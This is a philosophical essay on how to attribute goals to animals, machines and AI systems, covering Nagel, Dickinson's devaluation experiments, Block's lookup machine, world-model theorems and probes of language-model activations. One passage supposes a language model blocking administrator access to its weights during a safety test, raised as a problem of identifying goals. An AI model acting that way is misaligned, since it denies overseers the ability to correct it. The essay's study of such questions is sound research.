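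Agency can depend on a frame and still be a single concept. "Tall" has one meaning, although someone who is tall for a jockey may be short for a basketball player. Similarly, "agent" could mean something whose behaviour a goal explains much better than the observer's alternative explanations do. Observers with very different assumptions would still agree that it is worth attributing a goal to a good chess program and not to a stone. They would disagree mainly about borderline cases such as thermostats and wall-followers, as we should expect if agency has no sharp boundary.

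It is harder to say whether this relative concept also covers actual agents. Searle would say that the woman wants her key whichever goals an observer considers, and would want it even if there were no observers. A defender of one concept can reply that, once we have chosen which explanations to compare, the goal's advantage over the others doesn't depend on observers either. This is a good answer for the pattern in her behaviour. But someone still has to choose the comparison, and it is not obvious that her wanting the key depends on that choice.

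## Whether a system's behaviour points to one goal

Even when a system is clearly worth describing as pursuing a goal, its behaviour may fit several goals equally well. Nagel hoped to identify goals from behaviour alone, by finding an end that a system reaches from different starting points and despite disturbances. Okasha thinks no account of this kind has succeeded, because a process's behaviour heavily underdetermines its goal.

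### The marble in the bowl

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and it rolls back if someone pushes it up the side. So it meets Nagel's conditions, though few people think it has a goal. Babcock and McShea, who regard a falling rock as minimally goal-directed, could say the same of the marble. Nagel would disagree, because then almost any process that settles down would have a goal, and we would learn little from hearing that something has one.

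He added a condition called orthogonality to exclude the marble. The variables that govern a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. The marble doesn't meet this condition because its position on the side of the bowl fixes how strongly gravity pulls it back. In a steam engine with a Watt governor, the speed of the engine and the spread of the governor's arms depend on each other only because someone has connected them. If they were disconnected, any speed could occur with any spread.

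In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tests six versions of this condition, and none works. If two independent variables are enough, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, since changes in temperature alter its length. If the system needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum with a magnet under it qualifies. If those forces must also be coordinated, the condition excludes the regulation of water in the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the concentration separately. Nagel's last version allows a disturbance and its correction to depend on each other if the system's structure creates the link. But the marble in the bowl also meets this version, because the bowl's structure creates the link and smashing the bowl removes it. Requiring a complicated link doesn't help either, since Bedau imagines a pendulum whose length varies with the number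 of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it still has no goal.

Bedau thinks the marble's return to the bottom serves no goal because it does nobody any good. If an animal had an organ of balance made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, the same movement would serve a goal, because it would help the animal stay upright. Identical behaviour can therefore serve a goal in one setting and not in another. But the goal here is the animal's, not the marble's, and people pursue plenty of goals that benefit no one.

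A better reply is that the marble has no information that could be wrong. A candle under a thermostat can leave a room cold by warming its metal strip, whereas the marble responds directly to gravity and the slope. A dent halfway down the bowl "misleads" the marble about where the bottom is only if the marble's goal is the lowest point and not just any level spot, and its behaviour fits both goals. A similar doubt arises about the thermostat, because the candle doesn't mislead it if its goal is to keep its own strip at twenty degrees.

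### Several outcomes of one behaviour

When a thermostat switches the heating on, the boiler burns gas, the room warms up, the metal strip changes shape and the householder feels comfortable. We can find out which of these outcomes the device is regulating by separating them. If we put the sensor in a refrigerator, the heating will stay on however hot the room becomes, so the device is regulating the temperature at the sensor.

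Wright used the same kind of test to distinguish the plankton's goal, constant light, from the function of their movements, which is probably to avoid predators. Under an artificial lamp, light no longer indicates danger, but the plankton still respond to it. The goal and the function are harder to separate if the predators hunt by sight. Staying in dim water would then keep the plankton safe, and selection would have favoured both the dim light and the safety it brings. Okasha thinks convention probably plays a part in singling out "the" goal in such a chain, as it does with "the" function.

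In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that whatever controls a behaviour is its goal. They argue that organisms respond to markers, which are physical signs of the things that matter to them, rather than to those things directly. Blood platelets, for example, start a clot when they meet a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that an injury exposes. A mammal stops eating partly because its stomach is stretched, hours before the meal has nourished its tissues. By Wright's test, the goal of eating would be a stretched stomach, but Hill and colleagues hold that the goal is nourishment and the stretching is only a marker for it. By the same reasoning, light would be the plankton's marker for danger.

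The two interpretations differ when a marker appears without the thing it normally indicates. The same amino acids can be exposed on a fatty deposit in an artery, where they trigger a clot that blocks blood flow. Hill and colleagues call this a mistake, but if the goal were only to respond to those amino acids, the platelets would have succeeded. In 1984 Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised a related objection to Nagel, that on his account an immune system that persistently attacks the body's own cells would have their destruction as its goal. Hill and colleagues reply that the immune system is still directed at infections and has misidentified the body's cells. This reply is sensible, but it relies on a standard of correctness taken from what the organism needs to survive, not from the attack itself.

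Observing behaviour over a longer period can sometimes help identify a system's goal. The worm *C. elegans* approaches certain harmful bacteria because they smell like food, but after some experience of them it learns to avoid the smell. If the smell had been its goal, it would have had no reason to stop approaching it. Learning can therefore show that something was only a marker of the goal, although it may not show where in the causal chain the goal lies. The worm might be avoiding infection, or only some internal effect of infection. An animal that never changes its response doesn't provide this kind of evidence.

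### The stream that has dried up

The salmon whose home stream has dried up will never arrive, and the stream can't send signals to correct its course, so we can't tell where it is going from either its success or feedback from the goal. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole but no mouse appears. Why should we say that the cat is waiting for a mouse and not a bird?

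What an animal would do in other circumstances doesn't always show what its goal is. The cat would have chased a mouse if one had come out, just as the salmon would have entered its stream if there had been water in it. But the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream. Or suppose that its owner would have put down its favourite food just as a mouse appeared. The cat would then have ignored the mouse, although it had been waiting for one. We can try to exclude such cases by supposing that the cat's state of mind stays the same for long enough. This doesn't help with a bird of prey that tries to kill but always strikes badly and only wounds, because what it would do in other circumstances suggests that wounding is its goal.

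Woodfield considered adding that the behaviour would reach its goal if there were no obstacles. Tugby objects that we can't list every possible obstacle, and that if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the claim is only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it, which is trivial. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may instead be a real property of some systems that explains what they would do in other circumstances. The salmon could then have a goal even without a stream, but we would still need to know what makes it a goal of reaching that particular stream.

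It helps to ask what the present behaviour depends on, instead of what else the animal would pursue. A cat crouching at a mousehole would presumably leave eventually if someone blocked the hole, but it would stay if someone threw away all the cream in the house. So the crouching has to do with mice, not cream. Likewise, a salmon would be heading for a different stream if it had hatched there, which is good evidence about which stream it is seeking. But this test works because each salmon has retained something from its early life, so we have already started to rely on what is inside the fish.

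### A representation of the goal

Okasha thinks we should give up defining goals by behaviour and appeal directly to internal factors. His most promising candidate is the inner representation of a goal, which he suggested in place of Mayr's program. A system might, for instance, compare its actual condition with the represented one and act to reduce the difference. Appealing to such representations would deal with all the cases so far. A marble has none, a representation can specify one outcome among many, and a salmon can represent a stream that no longer exists.

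A young male zebra finch, for example, learns to sing by imitating his father and practises the song thousands of times. Hill and colleagues describe brain recordings in which cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, are more active when an attempt comes closer to the father's song. Nobody has to reward the finch for better attempts, so his brain must evaluate them against some internal standard. Hill and colleagues predict that birds also build nests to an internal standard, but this has yet to be tested.

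It is much less clear that growth works this way, since a tadpole's genes would have to represent the adult frog. Nicholas Shea and the biologist John Maynard Smith have defended versions of the idea that genes represent what they help to build. But a gene might contribute to a frog's legs without representing them, much as yeast helps to shape a loaf.

We have to judge bodily regulation case by case. Some systems may contain a set point, as a thermostat does. But if the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the concentration of water in the blood, 90 per cent could be the level at which their effects balance, and nothing in the body would need to represent it. If every goal requires a representation, we may have to deny that some of Nagel's and Mayr's standard examples have goals.

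A representation may also leave open which goal a system has. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and philosophers have long debated whether the state in its brain represents flies or only dark spots. This is the question about goals and markers again, applied to the frog's brain. Ruth Millikan argues that a state represents whatever it has to correspond to in order to be useful, which favours flies. On a view like hers, the representation alone does not settle what the goal is, because what the state is about depends on what makes it useful.

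Some animals may not need to represent a goal explicitly. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a 2024 study of mice which found brain cells that track an animal's progress through a task, and the same signal could serve tasks with different outcomes. They also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks. Another program, given a network's internal numbers, did no better than chance at identifying which task the network had learned. Goals may therefore be hard to find inside a system, but these networks only learned to sort data points, so the result is weak evidence about systems that plan.

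### Unity of purpose

A biologist may attribute a goal to a honeybee as shorthand for past selection. For this to make sense, the bee need not represent the goal, but she does need unity of purpose. In people, Okasha takes this to mean that their goals do not clearly conflict and that their actions tend to further those goals. Minor lapses do not matter, but if someone's aims and actions are too disorganised, we can no longer say what that person is trying to do. An animal's evolved traits must fit together in a similar way before it makes sense to treat the animal as an agent, even an as-if one. Traits can each have a function without fitting together in this way.

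In some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, genes on the X chromosome prevent the development of any sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so these males produce far fewer viable sperm than normal males. Losing those sperm has no advantage for the male, so it is hard to explain if we treat him as one agent trying to leave as many offspring as possible. It makes sense if we treat the X chromosome as the agent, since it no longer has to compete with sperm that lack it. But the chromosome has a goal in only a thin sense. According to Wilson, Okasha himself accepts that genes show neither goal-directed nor flexible behaviour, so the only reason to treat them as agents is that selection has favoured their effects. Wilson adds that a gene may seem to have unity of purpose only because we credit it with a single purpose, making more copies of itself.

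The second case is an ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*. Every evening the ant climbs to the top of a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, which makes a sheep more likely to eat it. The fluke must enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. If we treat the ant as a single agent, it seems to have two incompatible goals, since its foraging keeps it alive and its climbing puts it in danger. Treating the fluke as the agent behind the climbing restores a goal more convincingly than treating a chromosome as an agent does, because the fluke is a whole organism with many traits that serve its reproduction. But we still need the ant's own goal to explain its foraging, so we have to treat one body as the instrument of two agents.

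Okasha's third case is imaginary, though he thinks it is not far-fetched. A gene makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. Suppose she has one copy, her mate has none, and four of their eight pups inherit it. If half the pups normally survive, she raises four, two of them with the gene. If she kills the four without it, and the extra milk lets three of the other four survive, she raises fewer pups, but the number with the gene rises from two to three. So the gene can spread even though the killing works against the mother's goal of leaving surviving offspring. We can't explain the killing by saying that she doesn't want to waste resources, as we can when a rat kills her malformed young.

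Treating the gene as the agent explains the killing, but it doesn't give the mouse's genes a common goal. If she carries one copy of another gene, which her pups inherit independently of the first, the killing reduces the average number of surviving pups with that gene from two out of four to one and a half out of three. Selection would therefore favour genes elsewhere in the mouse that suppressed the killing.

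Wilson doubts that such cases force us to change levels. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria make the plant's male parts sterile. Saying that the plant "tolerates" this would not help us predict which plants become sterile, because a plant could be said to tolerate anything that happened to it. Wilson has a better example in the red fire ant, whose workers kill queens with a different version of a certain gene. The worker recognises the queen, probably by smell, and attacks her, so it is reasonable to treat the worker as the agent when describing the immediate cause. Similarly, Okasha's imagined mouse might really want to kill those pups. He argues only that the evolutionary explanation can't appeal to a goal of hers.

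Wilson is right that unity comes in degrees. If a single conflicting trait destroyed it, hardly any organism would count as unified, and human beings wouldn't either. Okasha requires only that internal conflict be largely absent. In practice, how much conflict is too much seems to depend on which behaviour we want to explain. A fly with the harmful X chromosome is unified enough for us to explain his courtship by his interest in offspring, but not unified enough for us to explain his sperm production that way.

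### Coarse and fine goals

Even when an animal is perfectly unified, we can describe its goal more or less precisely. Rajcic and Søgaard ask what a mouse in a maze wants when it heads for cheese. It might want that piece, any cheese, or anything that would relieve its hunger, and it might want to eat the cheese now or only to secure it for later. More generally, how can we tell whether a system is directed at an outcome with certain features or at an outcome with those features and one more?

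"Actual and As-If Agency" raises the same problem for AI systems. Safety researchers might want to know whether a language model is trying to block administrator access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. If it blocks access during a test, it might be trying to keep administrators out, to prevent changes to its weights, or only to finish its task without interruption. A researcher could check whether the model still blocks access when administrators can't make changes, or when the task is over. Such tests can distinguish between particular goals, but no finite series of them can rule out every more precise goal.

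Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, so they would rather observe how systems behave in realistic simulations than try to identify the systems' goals. They admit that people may later use the systems in ways the simulations did not cover. Bedau points out that organisms nobody has discovered presumably have goals too, which is a reason to resist the idea that goals depend on an observer's interest.

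A goal needs to be only as precise as the differences that matter to the system, so the fact that we can always describe it more finely is less of a problem than it seems. If a mouse would go equally readily for cheddar and brie, "cheese" describes its goal better than "cheddar" does. The woman looking for her key may have no view on whether a spare would do until somebody offers her one. Until then, her goal is indefinite on that point, though she is definitely not looking for her gloves. The problem is more serious when a difference would matter to the system but has never come up, because two systems that behave alike in every test could act very differently later.

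### When "its goal" has a definite answer

A system has a definite goal only if it responds differently when the outcomes that could be its goal no longer occur together, and only if there is some standard for whether its response was right. A thermostat with its sensor on a cold porch will overheat the living room. This is a mistake only if the thermostat's goal concerns the living room, and the householder provides that standard. The woman's own idea of her key provides the standard for her search. For the plankton, the standard may come from what selection favoured.

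These standards can give different answers about the same system, so we also have to say which kind of explanation we want. For example, we can attribute the goal to the honeybee only when we give an evolutionary explanation of her egg-eating, and only if the traits involved work together towards that goal and don't serve rival interests within the bee or the colony.

The chess program is a harder case because it always chooses the move with the highest score, even when the score is misleading and the move loses. If its scoring never changes, we could say equally well that it wants to win and failed, or that it wants a high score and got one. In that case, only the programmer's intention makes the move a mistake. If the program revises its scoring after a loss, so that the same position scores lower next time, we have good reason to say it was trying to win.

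## Whether behaviour shows what is inside the system

If a chess program loses a game and afterwards scores the losing position lower, we can infer, without inspecting the program, that something inside it must have changed. Perhaps behaviour can show much more than this about what is inside a system. If a system needs inner goals and some model of its surroundings to behave enough like an agent, then every sufficiently good as-if agent would also be an actual agent by at least one common standard. Experiments on animals give this idea some support. The main objection uses an imaginary machine that has a very large memory but no inner goals.

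### Devaluing a reward

A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food, or it may just be pressing out of a habit triggered by the sight of the lever. The two cases ordinarily look the same. Okasha describes two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for telling them apart. The goal criterion requires the action to depend on whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal. The instrumental criterion requires the action to depend on what it causes, so if food that followed one action starts to follow another, the animal must be able to learn this.

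Experimenters test the goal criterion by making the reward less attractive. In a 1981 study by Christopher Adams and Dickinson, rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free. The experimenters then took the lever away and made some rats ill after they ate the earned kind and others after they ate the free kind. Finally, they returned the lever and counted presses, but gave no food. If pellets had arrived during this test, a rat pressing merely out of habit could have learned that pressing led to food it now disliked.

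The rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than the others. They had never been ill after pressing, so they must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced these pellets and that these pellets were now bad. But in 1982 Adams reported that devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had earned about 100 rewards, but not in rats that had earned about 500. Practice had apparently turned an action done to get food into a habit, although the movement looked the same.

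A rat that keeps pressing the lever may not have formed a habit. Butterfill's rat had not yet discovered that it no longer liked sugar solution, so the solution was still a goal for it and it met Dickinson's criterion. An experimenter can distinguish this rat from one with a habit by letting both taste the solution away from the lever before the test. Butterfill's rat should then press less, while the rat with a habit should keep pressing.

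Okasha accepts that some kind of learning is probably necessary for acting on beliefs and desires, but he agrees with several critics that the instrumental criterion is too strict. An animal could act on a desire without being able to work out what would happen if it did something else. He prefers to say that behaviour is goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that it can't feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires. He admits that this criterion is vaguer. It also makes the verdict depend on how good people are at thinking of other explanations.

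### Two birds and a spider

When a predator approaches, a piping plover may pretend to have a broken wing to lead it away from her young. Carolyn Ristau found that the display depends closely on where the predator is and how it moves. She argued that the plover wants to lead the predator away, since nothing else explains why her actions are so precise and well timed. But a bird could be just as precise if she followed a rule such as "flutter where the predator can see you, on the side away from the nest, and go back if it stops following". One could test this with a model predator that headed for the nest whenever the bird pretended to be injured. If she stopped pretending, that would be good evidence that she wanted to lead it away. If she continued, she might be following a rule, or she might want to lead it away but be slow to learn.

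The evidence for scrub jays is better because experimenters have varied the birds' past experience. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported in 2001 that jays that had stolen food from other birds often moved their own food to new hiding places if another bird had watched them hide it. Jays that had never stolen rarely did this, even though they had been watched too. So the sight of another bird can't be the whole explanation.

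In 2012 Elske van der Vaart and colleagues proposed a simpler mechanism. They built a simulated jay that moved its food because of stress and memory lapses, without any idea of what other birds know. James Thom and Clayton then tested the model's central assumption, that stress makes jays hide more food, on real jays and found no evidence for it. This counts against one simple mechanism, but others may remain.

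Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew studied how *Portia* spiders choose detours by building artificial routes, leaving a gap in some, and filming where the spiders' main eyes pointed. The results suggest that a spider's gaze follows horizontal lines and turns back where a line breaks off, so the spider ends up facing a complete route.

Okasha's conclusion that *Portia* does not plan may still be too strong. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders. Each spider saw its prey from the top of a tower, then had to climb down and choose between two walkways with the prey out of sight. Sometimes it had to pass the start of the wrong walkway to reach the right one. All 15 species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one. A rule based only on what the spider can see at that moment doesn't explain this, because the spider must have kept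 some record of what it saw from the tower. The spider may use the simple rule to pick a route and the record to stick to it.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could converse as sensibly as a person for an hour. Only so many characters fit into an hour's typing, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagined programmers who list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers.

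A similar machine for goals would be a robot with a table that lists, for every series of sights and sounds possible in an hour, what the woman looking for her key would do next. The robot would search the coat, then the sofa, and stop if someone said that the key was at her sister's house. It would also pass any version of Dickinson's tests that fits into an hour, since the table includes those cases. The robot's behaviour would be as predictable from the intentional stance as the woman's, so by Dennett's definition it would want the key. Yet nothing in the robot would stand for the key or weigh one place against another, unless the table as a whole counts as doing so.

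One objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Even a heater device with only two possible readings has 2^100 − 1 histories over a hundred steps, so its table would need more than 10^30 rows. This does not refute Block, who was asking what intelligence is and needed only a machine that is possible in principle. But this practical limit makes behaviour much better evidence of what is inside real systems. If something the size of a spider or a laptop behaves well in far more situations than it could store replies for, it must be working out what to do from something more compact than a list.

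### What a capable agent must contain

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that some kinds of competence require information about the world. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see the current state and has at least two actions. The chances of moving from one state to another never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some series of actions. The agent receives a goal and never acts at random. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

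By the theorem, the policy then determines every transition probability *p* in the environment to within √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))). For example, suppose an action works half the time. If an agent is perfect at goals with up to 101 sub-goals, its policy determines this probability to within about 0.07. If the agent is only half as successful as it could be, the error is still at most 0.10.

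The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens on 30 per cent of attempts. Before ten pushes, we ask it to press the left button to bet that the door will open at most *r* times, or the right button to bet that it will open more than *r* times. When *r* is 2, the right button is better, with a 62 per cent chance of success. When *r* is 3, the left button is better, with a 65 per cent chance. We can infer from where the robot switches buttons that the door opens on between a quarter and just over a third of attempts. More pushes would give a more accurate figure.

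This result depends on the agent planning over several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from the policy of an agent that is perfect only at goals for the next step. Such an agent only needs to know which of two immediate actions is better, not by how much. The theorem therefore does not apply to the thermostat or the honeybee, which cannot take on new goals.

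Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent learned from records of random actions and failed completely at some goals, which the theorem assumes does not happen. Even so, the average error in the recovered probabilities was low, and it fell as the agent became able to handle longer sequences.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The extended theorem holds even if the agent can't see anything. The goals concern what actually happens, so a blind robot still has to know how often the door opens to press the right button. It can then move at random until it has made its ten pushes, because there is no time limit. If the goals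 concerned only what the robot observes, a robot that always observed the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for being slow might also make the result false.

### Whether a stored table contains a model

The word "contain" can suggest more than Richens and colleagues mean. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator. Richens and colleagues use it for an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which they recover by asking the agent what it would do, without looking inside it.

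A stored table would therefore pass. Richens and colleagues count as an agent any rule that takes a history and a goal and gives an action, and a table can be such a rule. For the sticky door, the table would need eleven rows, one for each value of *r* from 0 to 10. The first three would read "right" and the other eight "left". We can work out from the table that the door opens about three times in ten, but no row contains that number, and the robot does not use it when it looks up a row.

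Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They say the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and that the theorem supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. The theorem also doesn't show how the information got into the policy. Whoever filled in the table may have known the probabilities, found the right entries by trial and error, or been extremely lucky.

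The theorem is more informative if we also know how much the agent can store. The environment in the experiment has at most 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. Without restrictions on which states can follow which, it has 2 × 10^21 ten-step histories, and a full table would need an entry for every combination of history and goal. A small agent that succeeds must therefore use something much more compact. This might be a model like the one Richens and colleagues recover, or a set of shortcuts that work well together and from which an observer can calculate the same probabilities.

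### Distinctions an agent must remember

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that an agent's performance can show that its internal states differ. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event is 90 per cent likely after the first and 10 per cent likely after the second. An agent must bet on whether the event will happen. If it is in the same internal state after both histories, it must bet the same way after both, or at random with the same odds. It will then be right half the time on average, although it could have been right 90 per cent of the time. An agent that is right more than half the time on average must therefore be in different states after the two histories.

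A table can satisfy this condition too, but only if the machine stores which history has occurred and doesn't look up just the latest observation. So good performance does require an inner difference, whatever its form. Dickinson's experiment supports the same kind of inference. Two rats face the same lever but press at different rates depending on which pellets made them ill, so something in the rats must differ in a way that reflects that experience.

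Nayebi states two limits to the result. First, an agent needs to track only the distinctions that its tasks test. Second, simple bets don't show exactly how likely the agent takes an event to be, because it will bet on the event whether the chance is 60 per cent or 90 per cent. To find that out, we have to offer it a choice between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds. For example, the lotteries would show how confident the woman is that her key is in the coat, while simple bets would show only that she thinks it is probably there.

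### A thermostat's beliefs

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Later writers pointed out that the theorem does not show what the title claims. Richens and colleagues note that, under the theorem, even a policy that always takes the same action would count as a model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove a different version, in which the model consists of beliefs that an observer can attribute to the regulator.

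They assume that time passes in steps and that nothing happens at random. The observer chooses which conditions count as good. The system is a good regulator if conditions stay good for ever from some set of starting points. The theorem states that an observer can then interpret the system as having beliefs about its surroundings, that these beliefs change sensibly as it receives information, and that according to them its goal is always satisfied. The system doesn't have to observe its surroundings completely.

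For example, suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat switches the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and leaves it unchanged at 20. The observer decides that anything from 18 to 22 degrees is good. If the room starts at 19 degrees with the heater on, the heater will only ever be on at 19 or 20 degrees and off at 20 or 21. So we can say the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 whenever the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 whenever it is off.

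These beliefs also change as they should. If the heater is on, the room will be at 20 or 21 a minute later. If the sensor then reads 21, the thermostat switches the heater off and so comes to "believe" that the room is at 20 or 21. A perfect reasoner would be sure that the room was at 21, but Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget information it no longer needs.

The same theorem lets us attribute a belief to a doorstop. It has only one state, so its belief never changes, however complicated its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They do not yet have an exact measure of the difference. They also insist that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, because the observer chose the goal and the boundary between the system and its surroundings.

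The theorem about regulators applies to almost anything that keeps things as an observer would like them, but it shows only that the system can be interpreted in a certain way. The theorem about general agents supports a stronger conclusion, that the policy carries accurate information about the world, but it applies to far fewer systems and excludes the doorstop. Neither theorem shows that anything inside the system stands for a goal.

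### Looking for goals inside networks

Researchers can record everything that happens inside an artificial neural network, which they can't do with a jay. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, begin by comparing two ways of producing a policy: choosing rewards at random and finding a policy that earns nearly as much as possible, or choosing a policy at random. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability that the first method produces it divided by the probability that the second does. They then train a classifier to guess which method produced a given policy. If the two methods are equally common and the classifier is 80 per cent sure that a policy came from the first, the policy's goal-directedness is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

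They tried this on 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. The best single clue was whether the policy kept the system in the same state. Policies made to earn a reward did this less often. A small neural network was no better at using such clues than a simple statistical formula.

Xu and Rivera then trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word), and others from one random token in each text. The second kind of training was meant to resemble a game with few rewards, in which a player has to look far ahead. A classifier learned to distinguish the copies by their activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. It also worked on copies trained on a different set of problems, and it placed copies that had learned from ten tokens between the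 other two kinds. The training therefore left a detectable trace, but this trace probably has little to do with goals. A model that learns from one random token at a time is still learning to predict the next token, and there is no evidence that it looks further ahead.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B text maps of grids with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a grid contained a key but no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

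Arghal and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to read information about the grid from the model's activations. The best probe correctly identified the contents of about 70 to 76 per cent of the squares. On average, it placed both the model and the goal less than two steps from their true positions, even on the largest grids. A simpler probe, which could only add up activations with different weights, got 39 per cent of squares right on grids where the best probe got 76 per cent.

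The decoded maps suggest that some of the model's mistakes came from false beliefs. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the decoded map. Like the woman searching the wrong place for her key, the model may have been heading for the goal using a slightly wrong map. But some of this agreement must be luck, since there are only four moves and more than one is often correct. The model's behaviour also matched the real grid better than the decoded map, with about 87 per cent of the model's moves correct on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded one.

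Arghal and colleagues also tried to read the model's plans. Just before the model began to reason in writing, a probe correctly predicted its next move 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. After the reasoning, the figure rose to 66.5 per cent. The probe correctly predicted five moves in a row only 7.3 per cent of the time, though this was still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. It predicted these sequences better before the reasoning than after it. The researchers had the probe predict all the moves at once so that it couldn't work out later moves from earlier ones, which made it harder for the probe to do the planning itself.

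A probe that finds the goal square doesn't show that the model has reaching it as a goal. The probe also found walls, and nobody thinks the model has reaching those as a goal. A better test is to change the activations that seem to represent the goal and see whether the model heads somewhere else. Arghal and colleagues tried this by copying in activations from a grid with the goal or the model in a different place. Changing one layer at the places where the probes had worked made no difference. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or immediately before it gives its move. Replacing every layer where the model reads the grid is much like showing it a different grid. So a probe can read the goal's location from a layer where changing the activations has no effect, and it remains unknown which activations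 steer the model.

Others have had more success finding representations of the world. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Li and colleagues of a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The network contained a representation of the board that affected the moves it predicted. This is good evidence for something like a belief about the board, but not for a desire to win.

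### Whether an agent must be able to change its own rule

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* proposes a test that doesn't require finding goals or beliefs. It divides systems into three classes. A Class I system responds to its present input and has no memory. A Class II system also responds to past inputs, but according to a fixed rule. A Class III system's own activity changes the rule. On this proposal, only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not enough.

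The paper illustrates the classes with simulations of three devices. The first is a switch that passes its input on at one of two fixed strengths. The second is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. The third is a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. When the input rose and fell regularly, the ordinary memristor repeated the same cycle of voltage and current, while the adjustable one's cycle gradually shifted. One can therefore measure this kind of adaptation without first deciding what the system is for.

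It is less clear that the classes mark a real division. The paper gives on/off thermostats as an example of Class I and "bang bang" thermostats as an example of Class II, although these are usually two names for the same thing. A thermostat that leaves the heater as it is at 20 degrees has a memory, because what it does at 20 depends on what happened before.

The line between Class II and Class III is even harder to draw. Fixed equations govern how the third device adjusts its sensitivity. If we count its sensitivity as part of its memory, the device follows one fixed rule and belongs in Class II. Abel and colleagues made a similar point about adaptation when they argued that agency depends on the observer's choices. The paper rejects their view because agency could not then be an objective feature of a system. But to keep agency objective, the paper needs a reason to count one changing quantity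 as memory and another as part of the rule.

Following a fixed rule also doesn't seem to rule out having a goal. If the woman's capacity to adapt switched off for a minute while she went through her pockets, she would still be looking for her key. A defender could say that she is an agent because she normally has this capacity. But then the condition only identifies what sort of system can be an agent, not whether it is pursuing a goal now.

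### Behaviour, intervention and inspection

Suppose we want to know whether anything in a chess program represents winning, but we don't know how the program works. We can start by giving it positions that no one has ever played. If it does well in far more of them than it could have stored, it isn't just looking up moves. If it plays differently in two positions that look alike but have different histories (for instance, because castling is no longer allowed in one of them), it must keep track of that difference. However, we can't learn from its moves alone what form this record takes. We also can't be sure from them how the program will play in positions unlike any we have tried, which was Shah's worry about AI systems.

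We can then change what winning requires. Suppose we tell the program that the player who loses all their pieces wins. If it starts giving its pieces away, its play depends on what counts as winning, much as the rats' pressing depended on the value of the pellets. If it plays as before, it may not have winning as a goal, or it may be unable to process the new rule. Such a change can show which feature of the situation controls the behaviour, as the gaps in *Portia*'s routes did. But Block's table could include rows for the new rule too, so passing the test doesn't prove that the program contains a goal.

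If we look inside the program, we may find a number that is high in winning positions and low in losing ones. This is only a correlation, like the location of the goal square in the language model. To test whether the number works as the program's goal, we can reverse its sign. If the program then plays to lose, in every kind of position and by sensible means, the number does work as its goal. No single change to a stored table would have this effect, because changing one row alters only one reply.

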